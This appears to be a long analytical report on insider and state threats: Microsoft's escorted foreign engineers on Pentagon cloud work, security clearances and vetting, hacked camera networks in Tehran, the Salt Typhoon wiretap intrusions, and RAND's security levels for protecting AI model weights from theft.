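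In the plan that DISA accepted, Microsoft did not mention China. Nor did it say that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. An official reading the plan might well have pictured a new American employee whose background check was unfinished.

Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement and that the government approved it. The plan only partly supports this, since it mentioned escorts but did not indicate what made them controversial. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under Joe Biden, partly blamed officials for "not asking the perfect question", but also said that Microsoft should admit it was wrong.

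An outside assessor, Kratos, had examined Microsoft's compliance every year. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as the government's process requires. The company says it demonstrated the escort system to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A critical review does not always prevent approval. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that a federal programme authorised one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products although the programme's reviewers could not vouch for the product's security.

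Microsoft's better defence is that the escort was only one of several controls. The company logged each session, scanned code automatically for vulnerabilities and had an American employee review requests through a process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, considered the remaining risk "minimal". The logs mostly help investigators after a breach. Automated scanning is a real safeguard because it examines the code, whatever the file is called, but it can miss a harmful command that looks like ordinary maintenance. Lockbox is hard to judge from outside because Microsoft declined to explain how it works.

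### The changes, and whether anyone did harm

On 18 July, three days after ProPublica's first story, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. In a memo the same day, the Pentagon ordered officials to check that the department's IT was secure against attacks through suppliers and to review cloud companies' programmes against insider threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

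MeriTalk reported that a two-week Pentagon review followed. In late August Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, an outside audit and a further investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful into the code. The letter was a fairly mild sanction. ProPublica pointed out that the department could have sent a "cure notice", which can lead to a contract being terminated.

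Rules introduced in September allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the Pentagon's cloud and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned, according to ProPublica. Companies must log who took part in each session, their country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. In December, Congress wrote part of this into law, requiring the Pentagon to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to its cloud, ProPublica reported. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft had argued that escorted engineers had no direct access.

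Engineers in other countries may still be able to work under escort. Hegseth wrote in July that foreigners from any country should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems, but his office said in August that escorted foreign support with view-only access "may be deemed an acceptable risk". The requirement that escorts have technical skills is therefore probably the most useful change. It applies to every escort, and a malicious script from an engineer in a friendly country would do as much damage as one from an engineer in a hostile country.

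No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer harmed an American system or stole anything from one. As of ProPublica's 2026 podcast on the investigation, the Pentagon could not comment on whether its own inquiry had found anything. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether the arrangement might explain some past intrusions, but he had no example. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails through Microsoft's cloud. A federal review board blamed that theft on other security failures at Microsoft and did not mention escorts. The December law required the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees by June 2026, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

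### What a US clearance examines

Every escort had passed the check the job required. An applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators, most of them from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then look into the applicant's past, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant eligibility.

Adjudicators across the government use the same 13 guidelines, which Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues summarise for applicants in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. A problem in one area does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators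 weigh the whole record, good and bad, and resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

When assessing foreign influence, for example, adjudicators consider whether an applicant has close relatives or friends abroad, owns property in another country, or lives with someone whose foreign ties could create pressure. They also look for signs that a foreign government is already trying to exploit the applicant. Casual or infrequent contacts count for less, as do contacts the applicant has reported. An applicant with a brother in Shanghai could still get a clearance if the adjudicator decided that the applicant's ties to the United States were much stronger.

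The guideline on information technology concerns rule-breaking, not technical skill. Adjudicators consider whether the applicant has entered systems without permission, stored protected files on private devices or installed unapproved software, so someone who has never written a line of code could pass. None of the other 12 guidelines measures technical ability either. The investigation examines a person's "loyalty, character, trustworthiness, and reliability" (U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines*). A favourable decision means only that the person is "an acceptable security risk", according to DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021).

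These are sensible things to check before showing someone a secret document, which is what clearances are for. Supervising a software engineer requires different evidence, such as a practical test or a record of similar work. A more basic flaw was that the government had investigated only the escort who pasted the commands, not the engineer in China who wrote them. The escort's loyalty and solvency were no evidence about that engineer or about what the commands would do when run.

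### What continuous vetting adds

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years, so if someone got into trouble just after one investigation, it might go unnoticed until the next. Continuous vetting has largely replaced this system. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the government.

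Under the new system, computers regularly check a cleared person's name against criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If so, investigators gather the facts, and the agency may then help the person resolve the problem or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

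In late 2025, the checks produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a recruitment site's analysis of official figures. At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 cleared staff could expect about 113 alerts a quarter that nobody had already reported. People have to follow these up. In the spring of 2026, the number of alerts waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rated its progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

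Continuous vetting is good at finding things that leave a record, such as an arrest for drunk driving or a large unpaid debt. Debt can matter because a foreign intelligence service may offer money to someone who badly needs it. Vetting is much less likely to find a secret friendship or a change of political loyalty. Ding's talks with a Chinese recruiter and his job offer from Rongshu would not have appeared in an American court or credit database. The checks also don't cover an employee's work, so they would not have alerted anyone to a bad script.

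### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a check aimed directly at spying has a statistical problem, because spies are so rare. Some agencies require a lie detector test in addition to the usual clearance investigation. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Academies' National Research Council on whether such tests could protect the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories, illustrates this problem with an example.

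A hypothetical agency has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It gives them a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The council thought this was better than anyone should expect from a polygraph in practice. The agency must still choose how suspicious a score must be to count as a failure.

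| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The sensitive setting catches 80 per cent of the spies, or eight out of 10, but it also fails 16 per cent of the 9,990 loyal staff. Investigators would have 1,606 suspects, of whom 1,598 would be innocent. For half the suspects to be spies while the test still caught eight, it could fail only eight loyal employees, a false-alarm rate 200 times lower. The strict setting produces a manageable list of 41 people, but eight spies pass the test and remain at work.

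Passing the test on the strict setting only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. That drop is too small to justify no longer monitoring employees who pass.

The same test would be much more useful once other evidence had narrowed the list of suspects. If only 20 people had opened a leaked document and one of them was the leaker, a test with the error rates of the sensitive setting would typically flag about three innocent people and have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the leaker. Investigators could look closely at everyone flagged.

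The same arithmetic limits any screening of a large, mostly loyal workforce, including security clearances, though the council's example does not measure how well clearances work. A background investigation uses different evidence and probably has different error rates, and nobody outside the government knows how many spies hold clearances. Foreign relatives, debts and heavy drinking are far more common than espionage, so an adjudicator who refused everyone with one of these would turn away many honest people for each spy, while one who overlooked them all would have little other evidence to use.

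### Cleared people who spied

Two American cases from 2025 show how spies with clearances tend to be caught. In May the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who had a Top Secret clearance and worked with the division that looks for insider threats. According to the Justice Department, he had written to a friendly foreign government offering it classified information because he disagreed with the Trump administration. After the FBI received a tip about the offer, an agent posed as an official of that government, and Laatsch allegedly copied secrets onto a notepad at his desk and left them for the agent in a Virginia park.

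Michael Schena, a State Department employee, also had a Top Secret clearance. In September he received a four-year sentence for conspiring to pass defence information to people he had met online and believed to be working for the Chinese government. Cameras at his workplace had filmed him photographing documents on his computer screen.

Laatsch and Schena had both passed the clearance process. The evidence against them came from what they did with the information. Laatsch offered it to a foreign government and Schena photographed it, and investigators obtained the evidence through a tip, a sting and a camera. The cases don't prove that clearances are useless, because anyone the process rejected or deterred from applying would never appear in such a case.

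### The case for clearances

The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening could be worthwhile even when it detected few spies. People who expect a polygraph may decide not to break the rules, may admit to something they have already done, or may not apply at all. These effects depend on what people believe about the test, whether or not it is accurate. Background investigations plausibly have the same effects, since someone hiding a foreign handler would rather work for an employer that doesn't investigate. The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead an agency to relax its other precautions, and Microsoft's use of digital escorts is a good example of the same mistake with clearances.

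Clearances also make people easier to hold to account. Holders must report certain foreign contacts and outside activities, and failure to report can count against them. The government can act on much less evidence than a criminal court needs. An adjudicator reviewing a clearance would not have needed to decide whom Ding meant to help, the question on which his espionage convictions failed. An undeclared job as head of a Chinese start-up would have raised enough doubt to justify taking away his access.

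Clearance also lets a company receive classified warnings. If an American agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service is targeting a company's engineers, it may be unable to share the details with a security chief who has no clearance. A company needs only a few cleared people, perhaps the security chief, a deputy and an executive with the authority to act. For AI companies, this seems the easiest argument for clearance to accept, because clearing a few people costs little and no researcher has to wait for permission to work.

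### Whether to clear staff at AI companies

Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, proposes going much further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He would sort AI models by danger and protect the most dangerous roughly as the government protects nuclear facilities. Staff working on those models would need federal vetting, a clearance and continuous security training. The government would also audit the data centres and treat the models, and the methods of building them, as state secrets. Arnold argues that commercial firms cannot be expected to defend themselves against a determined foreign state, and that prosecutions like Ding's come only after the spy is inside.

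The most immediate drawback would be delay. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported in 2026 that a contractor's Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. Earlier figures counted only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, and by that measure a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret one 156 (ClearanceJobs (2026)). GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between the 2022 and 2025 financial years. Investigations have sped up considerably since then, though the Performance Accountability Council warns that a growing backlog could slow them again.

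Arnold himself says that leading models are advancing on timelines of months. A researcher who waited eight months for a clearance might arrive after the company had finished the model they were hired to work on. Many researchers would not wait that long. The council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting, and an AI researcher with offers from several companies has even less reason to wait. Clearances are also normally open only to American citizens, so a broad requirement would shut out many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on.

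Because vetting is slow, the government lets people start work before their full investigation is finished. About 80 per cent of the workers it vets start on a preliminary decision based on a few quick checks, according to incomplete agency figures. An AI company could do the same and keep new recruits away from the weights of its most advanced models until the full investigation was over. That would limit the damage a spy could do in the first months, but it would leave some well-paid researchers with little to do.

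It would be more practical to start by clearing the people who can copy a model's weights, alter its training data or administer the servers it runs on. There may be few of them, especially if the company first gives fewer people such access, which would improve its security even without clearances. Clearing this group would give the company some protection against recruits with obvious foreign ties, and some legal hold over the rest. Clearance is no check on their work, so a second engineer who understands the system would still have to read each change before it ran, as the Pentagon now expects of a qualified escort.

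Arnold's plan could be nearly as narrow, since he would leave most AI development unregulated. Its scope depends largely on which models count as high-risk. He suggests judging them by abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, but leaves the exact thresholds to a White House task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials.

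## Surveillance systems turned against their owners: Tehran's cameras and American wiretaps

A government's surveillance systems collect information that its enemies may also want. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a camera network or wiretap system can take that information without recruiting an insider, so security clearances do little to stop it. In March 2026 the Financial Times and the Associated Press (AP) reported that Israel had used Tehran's street cameras to help kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By then, Chinese hackers had gained access to the systems that American telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and the FBI was investigating a break-in to one of its own surveillance systems.

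### How Israel reportedly used Tehran's cameras

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. Subway cameras use facial recognition to pick out women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. The latest mass protests, in January 2026, ended in a crackdown that killed many thousands of people.

*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an AP report, found that the government had plenty of warning that outsiders could get into the network. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. The next year another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and it posted gigabytes of footage and internal data online. Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary said that during the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel used the cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National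 Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel."

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei near Pasteur Street in central Tehran. Two days later the Financial Times published its account of the camera operation, summarised in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026). Israel had gained access to the cameras years earlier and found that one showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. According to the Financial Times story, as reprinted by the Pakistani newspaper The News (2026), nearly all the city's traffic cameras had been hacked, and their encrypted images went to servers in Tel Aviv and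 southern Israel.

Software then turned the footage into files on individual guards. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that also drew on the Financial Times, the files included the guards' addresses, duty hours, routes to work and the officials each one protected. Intelligence officers call such a record a "pattern of life".

Neither news organisation explained the algorithms in detail, but the general method is easy to imagine. If a car parks in the same place at seven each morning, its driver probably works there. Software can trace the car's route home through other cameras, and guess which official the driver guards by comparing his working days with officials' public appearances. After some months, it can flag a day when the pattern changes, such as a Saturday when several officials' guards arrive at one building together. Khamenei's guards could therefore have given away his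 position even if he had avoided every camera himself.

Berman reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, did most of this work. On the day of the strike, Israel and the United States also disrupted mobile phone service around Pasteur Street, so that anyone calling to warn the bodyguards would hear a busy signal.

### What rests on anonymous sources

The AP confirmed much of the background from leaked data, public statements and earlier news reports. Hackers had repeatedly broken into Tehran's cameras since 2021, and at least one senior politician had said so publicly. This makes the story about Khamenei plausible, but it isn't evidence of what Israel did with the cameras in February.

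Both organisations relied on unnamed sources for that. The AP spoke to an intelligence official who knew about the operation and to another person who had been briefed on it. Both described the camera near the leadership compound, but only the second said that almost all the traffic cameras had been hacked and that algorithms had worked out people's addresses and routes. The Financial Times attributed its similar claims to two people familiar with the matter. Some of these people may have spoken to both organisations, so the two reports may not be independent. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the AP.

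It is also hard to tell how much the cameras mattered. The Financial Times described them as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, and said the CIA had a human source. The New York Times, which Berman quotes, reported that the CIA had learned Khamenei would be at his compound that morning, and that this determined when the war began. Amit Assa, a former official in Israel's Shin Bet security service, told the AP that cameras are important because they let officers confirm someone's identity before a strike. Israel might have managed to kill Khamenei without the cameras, perhaps with less confidence about who was in the building.

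In July, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the intelligence breach behind the killing was still open, according to an Israeli news report, כיכר השבת's *הייתי שם* (2026). Araghchi had been at the compound minutes before the explosion. He said the breach let Israel follow senior officials' meetings in real time. Such a breach could involve informers and phones as well as cameras.

### Why camera networks are easy to enter

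Search engines such as Shodan and Censys list internet-connected devices, so anyone can find cameras that need no password or still use the factory default. Paul Marrapese, a Californian security researcher, told the AP that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds, almost 2,000 of them in Iran.

Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* describes a less obvious weakness that Marrapese found in 2019. A small number of Chinese manufacturers had built millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells on shared software and sold them under dozens of brand names. Each device reported its location to a central server so that its owner could connect from a phone. Marrapese could use a device's identification number to find it, intercept connections to it and take full control without a password. The owner could not change the number,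 even by reinstalling the camera's software.

Government cameras are usually harder to reach because they sit on a private network. Matt Brown, who runs a security company, suspects that Tehran's did. But he says the designers of such networks often assume nobody hostile will get in, so they may not put passwords on the cameras. An intruder who gets past the outer defences can then open one camera after another. Scientific American suggests that Israel could have found a way in by buying the same models and having researchers take them apart to look for unknown flaws. There is no public evidence of the actual route.

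After a manufacturer fixes a flaw, someone still has to update cameras scattered across a city. Sanctions make this harder for Iran, which often relies on older equipment and pirated copies of Windows. Spies can also tamper with equipment before the customer receives it. In 2024, Israeli operatives used shell companies to sell Hezbollah pagers and walkie-talkies with explosives inside. They could use the same method to supply cameras with a backdoor, although there is no public evidence that they did so in Tehran.

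### Cameras that identify people

Older surveillance systems sent video to a data centre, where powerful computers analysed it. Many newer cameras do some of the analysis on their own chips, so an intruder may get the results along with the pictures. Brown found more than 150 number-plate readers openly streaming to the internet, sending each passing car's plate, make and model as well as the video.

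Some cameras similarly convert each face into a set of numbers that software can compare with others, even when the picture is too grainy for a person to recognise. The numbers don't include a name, but an intruder who also reaches the owner's database of faces could match them to names. An intruder with a photograph of a general might be able to convert it in the same way and search for him. A system that Iran built to find women without headscarves could therefore help a foreign service find the officials who run it.

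Israel may not have needed any of this, since it reportedly used its own AI tools on the Tehran footage. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told the AP that hackers used to need people to locate someone in footage, but AI can now do much more of that work. This ability is spreading. CTech's *How Israel’s AI surveillance breakthrough in Iran is reshaping global intelligence* describes Israeli start-ups, including Conntour and Airis, that are changing how governments analyse large video networks.

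### Iran, Russia and other people's cameras

Iran was hacking cameras too. From the first day of the war, attackers tried to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, according to Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026). They later looked for cameras in parts of Lebanon. Check Point, an Israeli security company, linked the servers involved to Iranian groups. All the attempts it saw targeted two Chinese brands, Hikvision and Dahua. They used five known flaws, the oldest from 2017, for which the manufacturers had already issued fixes.

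Check Point thinks Iran uses cameras to see where its missiles land and, in some cases, to prepare for a launch. The best-known example is from June 2025. According to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*, Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iran took control of a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science just before hitting the institute with a missile. Antoniuk's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes* reports that Refael Franco, a former Israeli cybersecurity official, said at the time that Iran was using cameras to improve its aim, but gave no specific evidence.

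Check Point recorded attempts to break into cameras, but its data don't establish how many succeeded or whether the footage affected where missiles fell. The company suggests that a surge in such attempts could warn of an attack. It saw a surge on 14 and 15 January, when Iran closed its airspace, but the war did not start for another six weeks. Hackers did break into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026).

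Ukrainian officials said in January 2024 that Russian intelligence had taken over two cameras in Kyiv, changed their angles and streamed the footage to observe air defences and infrastructure. More than 20 government agencies from several countries warned in 2025 that Russian state hackers were targeting cameras at logistics and technology companies. Ukraine apparently does the same to Russia. In August 2024, Russia's interior ministry told people in border regions to stop using surveillance cameras because Ukrainian forces were watching roads and military sites through them.

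Peter Singer, a researcher at the New America Foundation, points out that hacking a city's cameras is cheaper and harder to notice than flying a drone or using a satellite. The city has already paid for the cameras and put them where there is something to see.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that they can tap customers' calls when a court orders it. They do this with equipment called a lawful-intercept system. After receiving an order, the company enters the target's number, and the system copies the calls or messages and delivers them to the agency. Under a more limited order, for a "pen register" or "trap and trace", the agency gets only the numbers the target calls and the numbers that call the target. None of this requires AI, although an agency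 might use AI to analyse what it collects.

In 2024, investigators found that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into telephone companies in the United States and abroad. By December, there were about 80 known victims, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and later reports put the number of affected companies in the hundreds. The hackers obtained communications of about 150 prominent people, including associates of Donald Trump, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*.

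The first reports said that the hackers had got in through the wiretap systems. Critics of CALEA had always argued that someone hostile would eventually find a way to use access built for the police, and Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* judged in October 2024 that the case appeared to prove them right. In December, a senior FBI official said that the hackers did reach the wiretap systems but had not necessarily first got in through them. At two companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment. CALEA may therefore not have given the hackers their initial access, but it had required the companies to put a very valuable target in their networks.

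A list of wiretap targets could be more useful to a foreign service than the calls themselves. CALEA systems carry out orders under the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that covers foreign powers and their agents, so such a list could include Chinese agents. If China found an agent's number on it, it could bring the agent home, cut off their contacts or feed the FBI false information through the tapped phone. If the number was missing, China would have some reason to think the agent was safe. The FBI official would not say which of the foreign-intelligence systems the hackers had reached, so it isn't publicly known how much of such a list China obtained.

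The US government had been warned about telephone security two years earlier, in June 2022. A report for its cybersecurity agency, CISA, described "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, but the agency withheld it from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published the report, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the intrusions. That is possible, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the main weaknesses it described, an old signalling protocol called SS7, only for early reconnaissance and not to break in.

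T-Mobile fared better than its rivals. After months of looking for suspicious activity, its security chief Jeff Simon and three colleagues traced the hackers to a system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Many of the other companies' systems did not properly log device activity, which would have made a similar search much harder.

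### The FBI breach of 2026

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating suspicious activity on an unclassified system that holds the results of pen register and trap-and-trace orders. The intruder had exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations, according to a notice to Congress quoted in Alger's *Breach of FBI Surveillance System Considered a “Major Incident”* (2026). The data did not include call content, but the numbers alone can help a foreign service work out whom the FBI is watching.

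The FBI said the intruder got in through a third party. SOFX's *FBI Wiretap Network Breach May Have Exposed China’s Own U.S. Spy Operations* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, says the intruder used equipment belonging to a supplier of a commercial internet provider. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident", a legal category that only a few agencies use each year.

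Officials suspect China, and investigators have looked closely at Salt Typhoon, but the government has not publicly named a group. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a link to China. In a separate case in mid-2025, hackers thought to be working for the Russian state broke into the federal courts' case management system, CPO Magazine reports.

### Separating networks and encrypting data

Check Point advises owners to take cameras off the public internet, put them on a network of their own and tightly limit where that network can send data. After Salt Typhoon, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies similarly advised telephone companies to manage their equipment over a network isolated from the one that carries customers' traffic. This would make it harder for a hacker who breaks into an ordinary office computer to reach the wiretap system.

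Separation can also keep a hacked camera from endangering other systems. An Iranian general, Jalali, says that a 2022 cyberattack on the Khuzestan Steel plant began in the plant's camera network and spread to its core systems, according to Moser's *Iranian general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras*. His claim is unconfirmed, but attackers can use a hacked camera to reach other systems connected to it.

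Separating the network works less well when the owner treats everything inside it as safe. If Brown is right about Tehran, the cameras were already off the public internet, and Israel got in anyway. The FBI's system had a connection to an outside supplier. An insider can also get round the separation, as Marrapese told the AP. Each camera or server therefore needs its own password and updates even on a private network, and someone has to monitor the data leaving that network. The Tehran cameras reportedly sent video to Israel for years. Encryption would have hidden the pictures from Iranian technicians, but they could still have seen that the cameras were sending large amounts of data somewhere they shouldn't.

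Blocking connections from hostile countries is not enough, because an attack from China could appear to come from an ordinary address in Ohio. In August 2026 the Justice Department shut down two Chinese hacking tools that had infected internet-connected devices around the world. Hackers had routed their attacks through those devices to hide where the attacks came from (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*).

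Encrypting a camera's feed protects it from someone tapping the cable, but an intruder who controls the camera can copy the picture before the camera encrypts it. Encryption is more useful for phone calls and messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the two callers' devices hold the keys, so a hacker inside the telephone company cannot listen. The police cannot listen through the company either, which is why many of them dislike this kind of encryption. It still usually leaves a record of who contacted whom, the kind of information exposed in the FBI breach.

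### Bans on Chinese cameras

The United States has mainly dealt with Chinese cameras by banning them. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment, and in 2022 the telecoms regulator stopped approving new models from either company. There is a reasonable case for these bans. Hikvision's controlling shareholder is a Chinese state-owned group, and the Chinese government could order a manufacturer to hand over access or hide something in a software update, which good passwords would not prevent.

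But in the known cases of wartime camera hacking, the attackers did not get in through the manufacturer. Iran targeted Hikvision and Dahua cameras in Israel and the Gulf through flaws that their owners had failed to fix, and there is no sign that China helped. Iran could have looked for flaws in another brand if the owners had neglected it in the same way. Israeli intelligence reportedly broke into Tehran's network, which probably also contained a lot of Chinese equipment.

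The argument for banning Chinese equipment fits the American wiretap cases even less well. Salt Typhoon often targeted features of equipment made by Cisco, an American company, and a ban would not have stopped Chinese hackers from using weaknesses in American routers. In the FBI breach, the weak point was a supplier's connection, and officials have not suggested that the supplier was Chinese.

Bans are also hard to enforce. Marrapese found that a few manufacturers were behind dozens of brands, so a buyer can avoid a banned name and still install much the same camera. A congressional investigation found that Chinese state-owned telephone companies have kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite years of official action against them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their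 networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is the best evidence here that a supplier's nationality can matter, though traffic passing through a network doesn't prove that its owner took part.

A ban makes sense for cameras at military bases and other places that China would especially like to watch. For most other owners, installing updates and changing passwords would prevent more of the attacks seen so far than a ban would. Governments now also ban some foreign AI models, whose buyers have even fewer ways to check what the supplier has built in.

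### Whether to collect less

Iran had installed many of its cameras to control its own people. It would have been safer from Israel if it had not pointed cameras at the streets where its leaders' bodyguards parked, because there would have been no footage to steal. Conor Healy of IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, told the AP that the systems authoritarian governments build to protect themselves may make their leaders most visible to those who want to kill them.

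Deleting old footage is less effective than not recording it. If Tehran had erased its video after a week, Israel would still have had copies, because it was reportedly taking the footage as the cameras produced it. Deletion helps most against an intruder who gets in later and looks for old records, as Salt Typhoon did when it took Americans' call data.

Surveillance cameras can also protect people, so removing them carries risks. Cameras around a leader's home can record an assassin scouting the building, and a city that takes down its cameras may find it harder to solve murders. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of a special camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). If that is true, the services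 decided that the cameras might, at least for a time, be more useful to Putin's enemies than to his guards.

The argument for collecting less is strongest for cameras that watch everyone in case the footage proves useful. A city can keep cameras at a few dangerous junctions without storing the faces of everyone who passes, and it can turn off facial recognition where there is no specific need for it. These changes would remove much of what an intruder could use to follow someone across the city.

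They would help much less with wiretaps. The FBI's list of targets is sensitive even if it is short, and the bureau cannot investigate Chinese spies without recording which phones it is watching. It could delete the numbers from closed cases sooner and keep those of suspected foreign agents on a separate system that no outside supplier can reach. Phone companies would still need to know which lines to tap, so some of the most valuable numbers would remain on the networks that Salt Typhoon broke into.

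## RAND's security levels for protecting model weights

The weights of a leading AI model are a very large file, so their owner has a better chance of catching a theft than Google had with Linwei Ding's PDFs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what it would take to stop thieves ranging from amateurs to the intelligence services of the most powerful states. People who discuss security at AI companies now often use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

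The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and specialists from the US government. The team studied only theft, not tampering, and concentrated on weights because one file holds the result of all a company's spending on chips, data and research. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words, without the maker's restrictions. A model's design is valuable too, but many engineers need to know it, and any of them could leak it from memory.

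### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and each security level should stop the class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor logins, regular software updates, a log of access to sensitive files |
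| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer copies of the weights, several people's approval for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep the weights encrypted during use, vetting of investors |
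| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, exceptionally reliable suppliers only |

RAND's top two classes of attack can both come from the same country. The fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers its few top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

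The RAND team then listed 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine families. Four of these threaten any company: running hostile code on its machines, taking over employees' logins, breaking the login system, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten second copy of the weights. Four others involve entering buildings, going through suppliers, tapping lines or picking up stray electronic signals, and bribing or planting staff. The ninth is specific to AI and includes attacking machine-learning software and training a copy of the model on its answers.

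Hackers and spies have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight are probably feasible only for states. Strong defenses against one family of methods do not make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with excellent encryption can still lose its model to a bribed engineer.

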